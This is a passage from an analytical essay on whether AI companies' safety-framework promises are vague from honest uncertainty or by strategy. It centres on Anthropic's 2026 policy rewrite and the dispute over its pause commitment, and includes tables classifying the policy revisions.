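Habryka's complaint is mainly about what employees told him. He says that "on more than a dozen occasions" they compared the policy to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He had been asking them about an older complaint, that Anthropic had seemed to promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. By his account, they disputed that promise and pointed to the policy as the explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Some also told him that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed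 hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't.

Another critic, Ruben Bloom, remembers a similar sequence. In 2022, employees told him that the promise about capabilities was a reason to worry less. Later the reason was the policy, and Mowshowitz quotes Bloom as saying "that too has caved".

Before the rewrite, a critic complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at the company, answered that the conditions "are very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the document. When critics brought this up after the rewrite, Hubinger replied that he had been defending how clearly the policy stated those conditions and had never claimed that the company couldn't change them. He added that people should now give less weight to the original case for such policies, since it depended on governments turning them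 into regulation.

Hubinger's defence is correct about what he literally wrote. But someone who asks when a company would pause probably wants to know what it will do, and the company's power to change the rule is an important part of the answer. Habryka grants that the policy always said Anthropic could revise it, but he objects that people who predicted it would were "frequently dismissed and insulted".

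Karnofsky concedes much of this. He admits that the old policy looked more binding than it was, writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that," and wishes the first version had given less of that impression. But he denies that Anthropic broke a promise. He says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the 2023 proposal, and that he always expected an entirely new kind of policy to change dramatically. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had described the policy as a weaker sort of commitment all along. Karnofsky is a good source on the origins of the idea but a weaker one on what Anthropic's employees were saying in 2023, because he began advising the company about a year after it adopted the policy.

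Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He also thanks the company for announcing the change before it had violated the old policy, which he considers far better than quietly rewriting the text just before a release. Neither he nor Habryka, who calls the old policy "obviously unworkable", thinks Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. They argue that a company should face consequences for making a promise it wasn't going to keep, even if dropping the promise is right.

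### Two meanings of "commit"

The philosopher Robert Long, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks much of the disagreement is about the word "commitment", which is ambiguous. It can mean that a company will follow a rule until it announces a new one, as an office does with its opening hours. It can also mean that the company has given its word, so that changing the rule to escape it counts as breaking it. Anthropic broke its commitment only in the second sense. Long thinks anyone who called the policy a commitment should either have fought the change or now admit that they decided to break it.

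The document's provision for revision supports the weaker meaning, while the conversations Habryka describes encouraged the stronger one. A company can thus end up making different promises to different people without anyone lying. Employees talking to a worried friend stress the pause, and employees planning next year's work remember that the policy can be revised. Karnofsky notes that people now give different accounts of what changed, depending on what they thought the policy was for.

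Anthropic could easily have fixed this ambiguity by adding a sentence beside the promise to pause, saying that it might change the rule before the rule took effect. When somebody raised this doubt with a senior employee, the employee stressed how firm the text was. This is probably the critics' best evidence, because Anthropic could have said what it meant by "commit" despite any scientific uncertainty about future models.

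### How reliable the recollections are

Karnofsky says he is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what and who based important plans on those promises. He can't recall coming across such promises himself, and he has mostly seen people cite a quotation from Hubinger.

Habryka's account has the usual weaknesses of remembered conversation. He doesn't name the speakers, the conversations were informal, and he described them after an event that seemed to prove him right. The dispute also depends on a small difference in wording, and "we're committed to pausing" is easy to confuse with "our current policy is to pause" years later.

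There are still reasons to take Habryka seriously. He describes many conversations, Bloom reports something similar, and Hubinger's written comments have the same confident tone. Habryka also makes an exception for Karnofsky, which he would be less likely to do if hindsight had led him to remember every conversation as a betrayal.

The same caution applies to the critics' own claims of foresight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said after the rewrite that he had been right to call the policy empty. Habryka recalls him making similar predictions to a group that included Anthropic staff at a 2024 event, but a reader who looked for an earlier written version couldn't find one.

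Most of the critics' case doesn't depend on the private conversations. The promise to pause is in the 2023 text, and Karnofsky accepts that people could easily take it as binding. The further claim that employees gave stronger assurances than the document did depends on recollections of those conversations. Habryka's account makes that claim likely, but it can't establish how many employees gave such assurances or what words they used.

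### Deliberate design or motivated judgement

A company may benefit from loose promises without having planned them that way. Deliberate design would mean that somebody chose the wording because it would be hard to enforce, while motivated judgement requires no such intention. The arithmetic above is the same in both cases. It would also be the same if nobody's judgement were biased and the company revised only the promises that turned out to hurt it.

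Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited so much from the impression its employees gave that outsiders shouldn't consider it an accident. But the benefit alone doesn't show that Anthropic intended to give that impression. Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force the company to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%. Hubinger would have had little reason to make the prediction in public if he had known the promise was empty.

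Habryka doubts that the employees he talked to were deceived, since they drafted the policy and were almost certainly involved in changing it. He adds that they are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars, and often billions. If they were neither deceived nor lying, the most natural remaining explanation is motivated judgement, although they may instead have made an honest mistake about how politics would develop. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, says it was a mistake: "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

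Whether a company is sincere or cynical hardly matters to somebody deciding whether to rely on its next promise, because sincere people can drop a promise as easily as cynical ones. The difference matters more when choosing a remedy. People who are deliberately vague will look for loopholes in any text, so outsiders would need penalties. Sincere people under pressure might do better with just a clear rule and an outside judge.

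### Seventy-five company documents

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how AI companies write about safety in general. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results for each company. Of the 75 documents, 38 were updates such as blog posts on policy changes, 28 were opinion pieces and 9 were help or research pages. Two of the researchers developed a list of themes by labelling samples independently and comparing the results, and one then labelled the whole collection. Their method, critical discourse analysis, examines how language establishes authority and makes some arrangements seem natural.

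De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across themselves, users and governments, but were much vaguer about who would answer for actual harm. The companies also described safety as a process that is never complete. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that despite its efforts before release, "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The researchers conclude that the documents' emphasis on AI's unpredictability "created leeway for failures".

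This shows how talk of uncertainty can serve a company, but it is weak evidence about why companies talk that way. OpenAI's sentence is true, and an honest company would write it too. To distinguish honest uncertainty from strategic vagueness, the researchers would have needed to compare these statements with, for example, how the same companies write about matters they understand well. Few of the documents were safety frameworks, and the researchers stopped collecting them in July 2025, before the rewrite at the centre of the pause dispute. De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and don't generalise, and that they saw only public documents from three companies.

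### What departing staff have said

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, is probably better placed than most to know whether the company's wording was loose on purpose. According to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026.

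Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He also wrote that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that a single mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also believes the push for safety has to come from outside the companies.

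The former OpenAI safety staffer wrote that his former colleagues "try to make good choices" but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) summarizes his complaint as one about culture, not a missing rule.

This testimony counts against the idea that OpenAI planned its loose wording. Robinson led the drafting of the document that promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk, and he was leaving with harsh criticisms. Yet the reasons he reportedly gave were haste, lack of experience and too much faith in trial and error. This better fits motivated judgement, in which well-meaning people work too fast to question a convenient approach. It is only modest evidence, though, because someone who led the drafting has an obvious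 reason not to blame the wording.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. These measures improve the safeguards, but Robinson objected to relying on improvements made after something goes wrong. The company also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. That would answer his objection, but it is another imprecise promise because OpenAI decides what it can safely manage.

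Earlier departures were similar. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes a letter in which Sharma wrote of seeing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Sharma seems to be describing motivated judgement, but the remark is too general to be much evidence about safety frameworks. Karnofsky's account of pressure over thresholds is more useful.

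Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to describing deliberate control over wording. He told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Kokotajlo was talking about research on AI risks, however, and none of these former employees has described the same staff shaping the text of the Preparedness Framework.

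People who resign in protest are more critical than those who stay, while those who stay have salaries and shares to protect. Neither group is neutral, so a specific account of who changed a sentence and why would be better evidence than many general complaints.

### Whether critics would accept any revision

Defenders of the companies can reply that some critics would see bad faith whatever a company did. These critics would call a loosened promise a betrayal of the public, a tightened one proof that the old version was inadequate, and an unchanged one a sign that the company is ignoring the evidence. Because the accusation fits every outcome, it isn't evidence of bad faith. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that "the mere fact of loosening previous commitments is per se bad".

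Harsh criticism may also discourage precision. Anthropic drew much of this anger because it had written a fairly clear sentence about pausing and then withdrew it, which a company that never wrote one could not do. In the arithmetic above, angrier critics raise *R*, the damage from a broken promise that outsiders can prove. A company that isn't sure it will want to keep its promise can loosen the wording, which lowers *d*.

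Karnofsky also disputes that Anthropic's promises demanded little of it. He says the policy led the company to build much stronger defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, in areas such as biological weapons. This took work from many teams that had other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy. Revising the policy was also slow, and he says that "we can revise anytime" is not remotely accurate. If he is right, the promises changed what Anthropic did, at least where keeping them was manageable.

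The charge of automatically assuming bad faith fits Yudkowsky better than the other critics. He says he never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy, and he asks people to judge his cynicism only by final outcomes, not by promises a company has yet to keep. By that standard, a company could behave well for years and earn no credit. Habryka supported dropping the old policy, and Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for implementing its stronger safeguards. Both might have had much less to complain about if the company had called its promise provisional in 2023.

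Mowshowitz has also said that he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and the pause significantly hurts the company. That is a fair test, but a company that hasn't paused hasn't necessarily failed it, since there may have been no good reason to pause. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that, in his opinion, Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system.

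## What each reading predicts, and how much an observation can show

Mowshowitz has offered to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses at real cost, and the offer is useful because he made it before he knew what would happen. People can approach the rest of the dispute the same way by writing down what each reading predicts before they check the record.

### Six predictions

| What to look at | Honest-uncertainty reading | Strategic reading |
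|---|---|---|
| Direction of revisions | Promises tighten and loosen as evidence comes in. | Costly promises mostly loosen. |
| Precision as a threshold nears | Wording becomes more exact, because the company has a relevant model to study. | Wording stays loose or gets looser, because exact wording would soon bind. |
| Location of precision | Promises are exact where the company knows the facts, even if keeping them is costly. | Promises are exact where keeping them is cheap, whatever the company knows. |
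| Consistency across audiences | Recruits, regulators and investors hear the same account of how firm a promise is. | The promise sounds firmer to people who want caution. |
| Cheap chances to clarify | The company takes them. | The company leaves the doubt in place. |
| Conduct when a promise becomes costly | The company keeps it, or announces a change beforehand and gives new evidence. | The company reinterprets it, changes it quietly, or decides that it doesn't apply. |

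If a company's promises are honest best guesses, some should turn out too strict and others too lax, because a company that can already foresee loosening a promise should write the looser version now. Yudkowsky has this in mind when he asks people not to "always be surprised in the same direction". But the errors only balance out over many separate guesses. Promises from the same year probably rest on the same guess about politics, and if that guess is wrong, they may all loosen together. For this reason, Zhu (2026), who collected every retrievable public version of twelve companies' frameworks for *Silent Revision*, doesn't treat an even split between loosening and tightening as the normal result.

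Anthropic itself has more or less made the prediction about precision. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company can't yet give highly specific detail about future tests and safeguards but hopes its recommendations will become "increasingly specific over time". Anyone can check later versions to see whether they do.

The location of the vagueness is harder to test, because the things a company knows best, such as its own procedures, are often also the least burdensome to commit to. The informative cases are those where the two differ, such as the missing promises on staffing and spending, which ignorance can't explain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve companies on 65 criteria, similarly suggests that some gaps may be an "adoption problem", where AI companies haven't taken up mature practices from other industries,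 while others may be an "innovation problem", where nobody has developed the practice yet. Honest uncertainty explains the innovation gaps much better than the adoption gaps.

Research on company earnings forecasts suggests that a statement can be vague both because the speaker is uncertain and because vagueness serves the speaker's interests. Managers choose how precise a forecast to give, and the true figure comes out later. *The Roles That Forecast Surprise and Forecast Error Play* examines 16,872 forecasts from 1995 to 2004. Managers were less precise when their forecasts turned out to be further from the truth, which is a sign of real uncertainty. They were also less precise when the news was more surprising, especially when it was bad. *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013) describes research that ties precision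 more directly to self-interest. It found that managers tended to choose the form of a forecast to increase or reduce its impact, depending on which they wanted.

Exact wording doesn't prove honesty either. Hayward and Fitza (2017), in *Pseudo-Precision?*, argue that leaders use more precise forecasts after a setback to seem more in control. Safety frameworks are also harder to judge than earnings forecasts, because usually no later figure shows how uncertain the company was.

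Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who questioned Anthropic staff after the 2026 rewrite, gives the most specific list of claims about consistency across audiences. According to Mowshowitz's account of the exchange, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the company or its staff had presented the commitments as firmer than they were when dismissing critics, when recruiting people worried about safety, and when arguing for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, expected that some of the dismissing had happened and agreed that the policy "definitely played some role" in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation because he thought the voluntary promises were meant to make binding rules more likely.

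### How far one observation moves the odds

Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.6 if the strategic reading is true and 0.3 if the honest-uncertainty reading is true. It is twice as probable under the strategic reading, so its likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. To update, multiply the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Someone who starts at even odds moves to 2 to 1 in favour of the strategic reading, or from 50% to about 67%. Someone who starts at 9 to 1 in favour of honesty moves to 9 to 2, or from 90% to about 82%. They can therefore disagree about the company even if they agree on how strongly the evidence favours the strategic reading.

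The absence of the observation is also evidence. It has a probability of 0.4 under the strategic reading and 0.7 under the honest one, so it moves even odds to 7 to 4 in favour of the honest reading. A critic who would count the observation against the company has to give the company some credit when it doesn't appear.

An observation that favours one reading may favour it only slightly. Take Mowshowitz's test, and suppose that over a period of years an honest company has a 10% chance of making a long, costly pause and a strategic company has a 1% chance. A pause would be strong evidence of honesty, favouring it by 10 to 1. The absence of a pause would favour the strategic reading by only 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

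Three independent observations, each with a ratio of 2, would move even odds to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or about 89%. "Independent" means that, under each reading, seeing one of them doesn't make the others any more likely. AI companies' decisions often aren't independent in this sense. For example, a company might conclude that governments aren't going to regulate, and for that reason drop a promise to pause, soften a security requirement and add a clause about rivals. A reader who knows about the first change would expect the other two under either reading, so their ratios are close to 1 and the total stays at about 2 to 1.

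Partial overlap gives a combined ratio in between. Suppose that, given what the reader has already seen, each later change has a probability of 0.9 under the strategic reading and 0.75 under the honest one. Each then contributes a ratio of 1.2, and the total is 2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 2.9 to 1.

Ignoring the overlap gives absurd results. Zhu counts 56 changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. If each were an independent observation with a ratio of 2, that document would put the odds at about 72 quadrillion to 1. For most purposes it is safer to treat a rewrite as one decision, or a few.

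The probabilities are also judgements. If the 0.6 could reasonably be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and the 0.3 anything from 0.2 to 0.5, the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 3.5. People who write down their numbers before looking at the evidence can at least avoid adjusting them to suit the answer they wanted.

### Other explanations for the same conduct

The two readings don't cover every possibility, and a third explanation can change the result a lot. Suppose someone thinks honest uncertainty, strategy and motivated judgement are equally likely, then observes something that has a probability of 0.3 under honest uncertainty and 0.6 under each of the other two. They should now give the three explanations probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The strategic reading is twice as probable as the honest one but still more likely to be false than true.

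At least five other explanations can make the test less clear in this way. The table shows roughly where each one resembles the two main readings.

| Explanation | Resembles the strategic reading in | Resembles the honest-uncertainty reading in |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated judgement | Direction of revisions, location of precision, conduct when costly | Consistency across audiences, chances to clarify |
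| Openly admitted competition | Direction of revisions, conduct when costly | Consistency across audiences, chances to clarify |
| Legal caution | Precision near a threshold, location of precision, chances to clarify | Conduct when costly |
| Haste | Precision near a threshold, chances to clarify | Direction of revisions, location of precision |
| Compromise among authors | Consistency across audiences, location of precision, chances to clarify | Direction of revisions |

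Motivated judgement is the hardest to tell from strategy, because interest influences the result in both cases. A company's private papers are probably the best place to look for a difference. People who choose loose wording on purpose know that it is loose, and may have a clearer private version of what they intend to do. People who have talked themselves into a convenient view will write much the same thing in private as in public. Thomas says there was no "secret internal RSP" with clearer rules, only the authors' intent, something like case law, and drafts of less ambiguous policies that "took ages to ship". He also says the early versions had "huge decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through". He is an employee, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his account is some evidence against a deliberate plan.

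A company can loosen its promises because of competitive pressure and be open about the reason. Anthropic attributes its 2026 change to a "collective action problem", in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if careful developers stop while others carry on. This could explain why promises become weaker but not why they become vaguer, since a company can write down exactly what it will do if its rivals adopt certain safeguards and what it will do if they don't. Karnofsky answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company has trouble finding out what safeguards its rivals have. If competition is the real reason, promises should tighten again once rivals accept the same rules.

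Legal caution has become a more plausible explanation for vague wording now that California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which gives lawyers a reason to remove any sentence that a court could hold against the company. Anthropic's separate compliance documents may be an example of this caution, or may just be tidy drafting. A company worried about liability should loosen its wording around the time a law takes effect and then carefully keep the promises that remain. A company that is vague for strategic reasons has less reason to be careful about keeping them.

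Haste leaves gaps in promises whether they are easy to keep or demanding. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's new policy would ideally require external review of its risk reports at a somewhat lower level of capability than it does. He partly blames "our time constraints" and suggests that a later version might fix it. Outsiders can easily check this kind of explanation against later versions, because haste becomes less plausible each time a company revises the document and leaves the same gap.

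Vague wording that comes from a compromise among authors can look very much like deliberate vagueness. Staff who disagree about a security standard may all accept the same phrase because each group can read its own view into it. They will then describe the promise differently to outsiders, and nobody will want to clarify it because that would restart the argument. Early drafts would show whether the wording came from such a compromise.

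Zhu offers a good model for separating explanations like these. One theory, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, is that specialised staff see only their own part of an organisation's work. If so, a company's account of its revisions should have gaps throughout. Another theory is that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that is partly separate from what they do, in which case the missing changes should mostly be unfavourable ones. Both theories predict incomplete accounts, so Zhu looked at which changes were missing. The pattern fits the second theory better, but Zhu doesn't infer intent, because the people who write these accounts may just be keen on the new measures they describe.

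### Why costly conduct tells more

A strategic company could read the table of predictions and imitate the behavior in the honest column wherever that is easy. It could fix small ambiguities, publish its reasons for each revision, and tighten promises it could keep without giving anything up.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when words alone can be informative. In its example, an employer doesn't know whether a worker, Sally, is highly able. If Sally would be happier in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job either way because it pays more, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. AI companies are closer to the second case, since careful and careless ones both want people to think they are careful. A statement that both would make has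 a likelihood ratio of about 1.

When interests conflict only partly, talk can still convey something, but it has to be vague. Farrell and Rabin describe a model by Crawford and Sobel in which the speaker would like to seem slightly better than the truth. Suppose a company's real level of care could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and the company wants outsiders to believe a figure 0.1 higher. If it gave exact figures, it would inflate them and outsiders would discount them. Two broad descriptions can work, though:

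- "Not very careful" covers 0 to 0.3, so outsiders assume 0.15 on average.
- "Fairly careful" covers 0.3 to 1, so outsiders assume 0.65 on average.

A company at exactly 0.3 wants people to believe 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both averages, so it has no preference between the two claims. Companies above 0.3 do better with "fairly careful" and those below do better with "not very careful", so they all tell the truth. If companies wanted to seem better by 0.25 or more, even these two claims would stop being informative. Conflicting interests can therefore keep a company's claims vague even when it knows the facts and nobody is planning to break a promise. The model applies only to claims that outsiders can't check, so a company can avoid the problem by making a claim checkable.

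The other way a company can show it is careful is to do something costly. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) traces this idea to the economist Michael Spence. People only do what they expect to benefit from overall, so if an action benefits only careful companies, a company that takes it is probably careful. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 50 to any company. Publishing a framework costs 1, so every company publishes one. A pause costs 100 in lost revenue. A company that values the reduction in risk at 70 pauses, because its net cost of 30 is less than 50. A company that values it at 10 has a net cost of 90, so it doesn't pause.

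CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, written for policymakers, describes pledges as credible when backing down would harm whoever made them politically, financially or in reputation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States might reassure rival states, adds the stronger option of taking steps that make a promise difficult or impossible to break. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would probably be granting a veto that it can't take back.

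The same promise is also easier for some companies to make than for others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave 16 of its 65 highest scores to companies outside the five leading developers. Those companies may have better practices to teach, or they may find ambitious text easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry it out.

A company's sacrifices are imperfect evidence of its sincerity. Karnofsky accepts that a pause could be a credible sign of seriousness, but he thinks a company that proposes a draw is more credible when it leads the race than when it trails. A sincere company could therefore choose not to pause. And a company that makes sacrifices in one area may not make them in another. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in a confrontation with the US Department of War, and has more hope for stands a company takes now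 than for those it promises to take later. That seems right, although resisting a government doesn't show that a company would delay a profitable model.

### Whether motive matters if the effect is the same

A reader can judge whether a text constrains a company without knowing the company's motive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing" on accountability because companies report on themselves with no outside verification and revise their commitments unilaterally. When OpenAI dissolved its team working on superintelligent systems in 2024, this triggered no accountability mechanism. A company with excellent intentions would have the same weaknesses, and a legislator could fix much of this without deciding what anybody intended.

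The right remedy depends on why the promises are vague. If they are vague because the science is weak, paying for more laboratory trials should make them more exact. If they are vague because exact promises would be expensive, better trials will remove one excuse, but the company will probably find another.

Motive also affects whether flexible wording is a good idea. Karnofsky thinks a rigid promise to pause distorts planning and risk assessment at a company where many people are trying hard to reduce risk. If a company made the promise to look good, he expects it to have little effect until keeping it would really hurt, at which point the company will abandon it. He concludes that the promise isn't worth preserving in either case. He also admits that flexibility to do the right thing brings "flexibility to do nothing", and he relies on outsiders to compare what companies publish.

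This comparison leaves out the company in between, where many people are sincere but close arguments are usually settled by commercial pressure. A firm rule could help most there, because people arguing for caution could cite it. According to Karnofsky, a written goal worked this way for Anthropic's jailbreak defences.

The looser a promise is, the more a reader has to know about the people who will interpret it. Outsiders know roughly what to expect from OpenAI's requirement to halt development at the Critical level, whatever the company's motives are, at least once OpenAI has determined that the level has been reached. To guess how much safety "sufficiently minimize" will require, they need to know what OpenAI's leadership cares about, which they can't learn from the framework. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests assessing companies' trustworthiness outside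 their explicit commitments, for instance by checking whether they allow audits.

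## Which way the revisions have gone

If a company's policy states its best estimate of how strict it should be, the company shouldn't be able to predict whether the next version will be stricter or looser. If it already expects to loosen the text, it has a reason to loosen it now. Let *S* be the company's best estimate of the right level of strictness. Then

expected value of the next *S* = current *S*,

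where the company works out the expected value from everything it knows today.

Suppose a company thinks that safety margins of 4 and 8 are equally likely to turn out right. Its best estimate is 6, so it publishes 6. Later research will move the figure down to 4 or up to 8, which still averages 6. If the company gave 4 a 75% chance of being right, its best estimate would be 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. If it published 6 anyway, it could expect to cut the figure later.

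This rule is about the average change, so it doesn't require as many tightenings as loosenings. A margin of 6 might have a 90% chance of falling to 5.5 and a 10% chance of rising to 10.5. The average is still 6, although the company will probably loosen its policy. A run of small loosenings can therefore be honest if there is a real chance of a large tightening, for instance after an accident.

### When honest authors expect to loosen

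An exception also applies to a commitment that a company deliberately made stricter than its best estimate. The company might add a margin because missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, then reduce the margin as its tests improve. But any company can claim this afterwards, so the explanation deserves much more weight if the company gave it beforehand.

Part of Anthropic's first policy allowed for looser tests from the start. Anthropic (2023) designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached the abilities the company was worried about. If a model set off a test and the stricter safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training.

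Elsewhere the 2023 policy suggested that later versions would get stricter. It required new tests whenever a model's effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. More dangerous models might need tests at every doubling, or a larger safety margin. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental and could imagine a "substantial loosening" only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen the policy only in consultation with governments.

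The 2023 policy also barred Anthropic from considering the effects of other companies' language models when it measured how much danger a model added. Anthropic gave the risk of a "race to the bottom" as the reason. It could still consider better defences and information that had become widely available.

Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always had language warning that Anthropic might revise away key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. That is true of the 2024 version, which has a clause about rivals, but it gives the original 2023 version too much credit. The emergency clause in that version covered something much more extreme than ordinary competition.

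### Twenty-four changes to Anthropic's policy

The two tables below classify the main changes from September 2023 to version 3.4 (July 2026), leaving out minor edits and refinements. "Unclear" means the new wording requires more in some respects and less in others, or doesn't clearly change what is required. The first table covers thresholds, tests and safeguards.

| Version | Change | Stringency | Precision | Anthropic's reason |
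|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, Oct 2024 | Self-replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards, only more testing | Looser | Less | The abilities first considered don't need them |
| 2.0 | New threshold for automated AI research | Tighter | More | Rapid advances could outpace risk assessment |
| 2.0 | A case that a model is far from a threshold replaces prespecified tests | Unclear | Less | Fixed tests can miss risks or be too cautious |
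| 2.0 | Test interval rises from three to six months | Looser | More | Frequent testing crowded out better testing |
| 2.0 | General requirements replace the sixfold margin | Looser | Less | The science can't support a precise margin |
| 2.0 | Safeguards describe outcomes, with fewer specific measures | Unclear | Less | Room to adapt as understanding improves |
| 2.0 | Basic security no longer covers scaled or distillation attacks | Looser | Same | Models at this level aren't yet harmful enough |
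| 2.0 | Access controls and monitoring replace intensive attack testing for trusted users | Looser | Less | Safeguards should depend on the setting |
| 2.1, Mar 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tighter | More | To show what needs stronger safeguards |
| 2.1 | Automated-research threshold splits in two | Unclear | More | To show what needs stronger safeguards |
| 2.1 | Promise to define the next level in advance goes | Looser | Less | Abilities don't fall into neat levels |
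| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Looser | Same | The risks don't warrant the protection |
| 3.0, Feb 2026 | Company plans and industry recommendations replace required safeguards | Looser | Less | One company can't ensure safety alone |
| 3.0 | New roadmap of public safety goals | Tighter | More | To push difficult work forward |
| 3.1, Apr 2026 | Automated-research threshold refers to overall progress | Unclear | More | Readers found two possible meanings |
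| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of help with novel weapons | Unclear | More | To match the threat better |
| 3.4, Jul 2026 | Narrower automated-research threshold | Looser | Mixed | To capture runaway self-improvement |

The second table covers reporting and oversight.

| Version | Change | Stringency | Precision | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, Oct 2024 | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with more internal criticism | Tighter | More | A fuller picture for decision makers |
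| 3.0, Feb 2026 | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Tighter | More | Transparency and accountability |
| 3.2, Apr 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve reviewers | Tighter | More | None given |
| 3.4, Jul 2026 | At least 200 employees, not all cleared staff, see unredacted reports | Looser | Same | Sensitive information and company growth |
| 3.4 | Reports may describe the position up to 30 days before publication | Looser | Same | Late updates made thorough reports harder |
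| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report | Tighter | More | None given |
| 3.4 | Different outside reviewers may read different sections | Unclear | More | Clarification |

Altogether, 11 changes loosened the policy, 7 tightened it and 6 were unclear. Of the changes with a clear direction, 9 of the 12 to thresholds, tests and safeguards loosened the policy, while 4 of the 6 to reporting and oversight rules tightened it. Anthropic has mostly reduced its obligations for handling a dangerous model while increasing what it must disclose.

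Precision followed a different pattern, with twelve changes making the policy more precise and seven making it less precise. All seven are in the first table, and five of them also made the policy looser. None of the seven dates from after February 2026.

The new threshold for help with novel weapons shows why some rows have no clear direction. In February, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, which makes the threshold easier to meet. But the model must now be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which sounds harder than giving significant help. The new text is more precise. It says that "small number" could mean hundreds, and describes the team as having, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs.

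The tables rely mostly on Anthropic's changelog, which is incomplete. In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" to support a pause in training. The 2024 policy, its first major revision, required the company to have procedures for pausing and to prepare internal stakeholders for the possibility. It dropped the promise about finances, but the changelog doesn't mention this. Zhu found that the changes missing from companies' accounts are mostly unfavourable, so the tables probably understate the loosening.

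Another unlisted change concerns the word "catastrophic". The 2023 policy illustrated it with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead refers, in a footnote, to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, and gives no figures. Legal caution is a better explanation for this change than scientific uncertainty, because the company was able to give figures in 2023 and the footnote leaves statutory definitions to its separate compliance documents.

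### The interval, the margin and the next level

In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It said the delay had let its teams get better performance out of the models, which made the tests better. The new policy then doubled the testing interval. A short grace period would have covered the three days, so the overrun alone doesn't justify doubling the interval.

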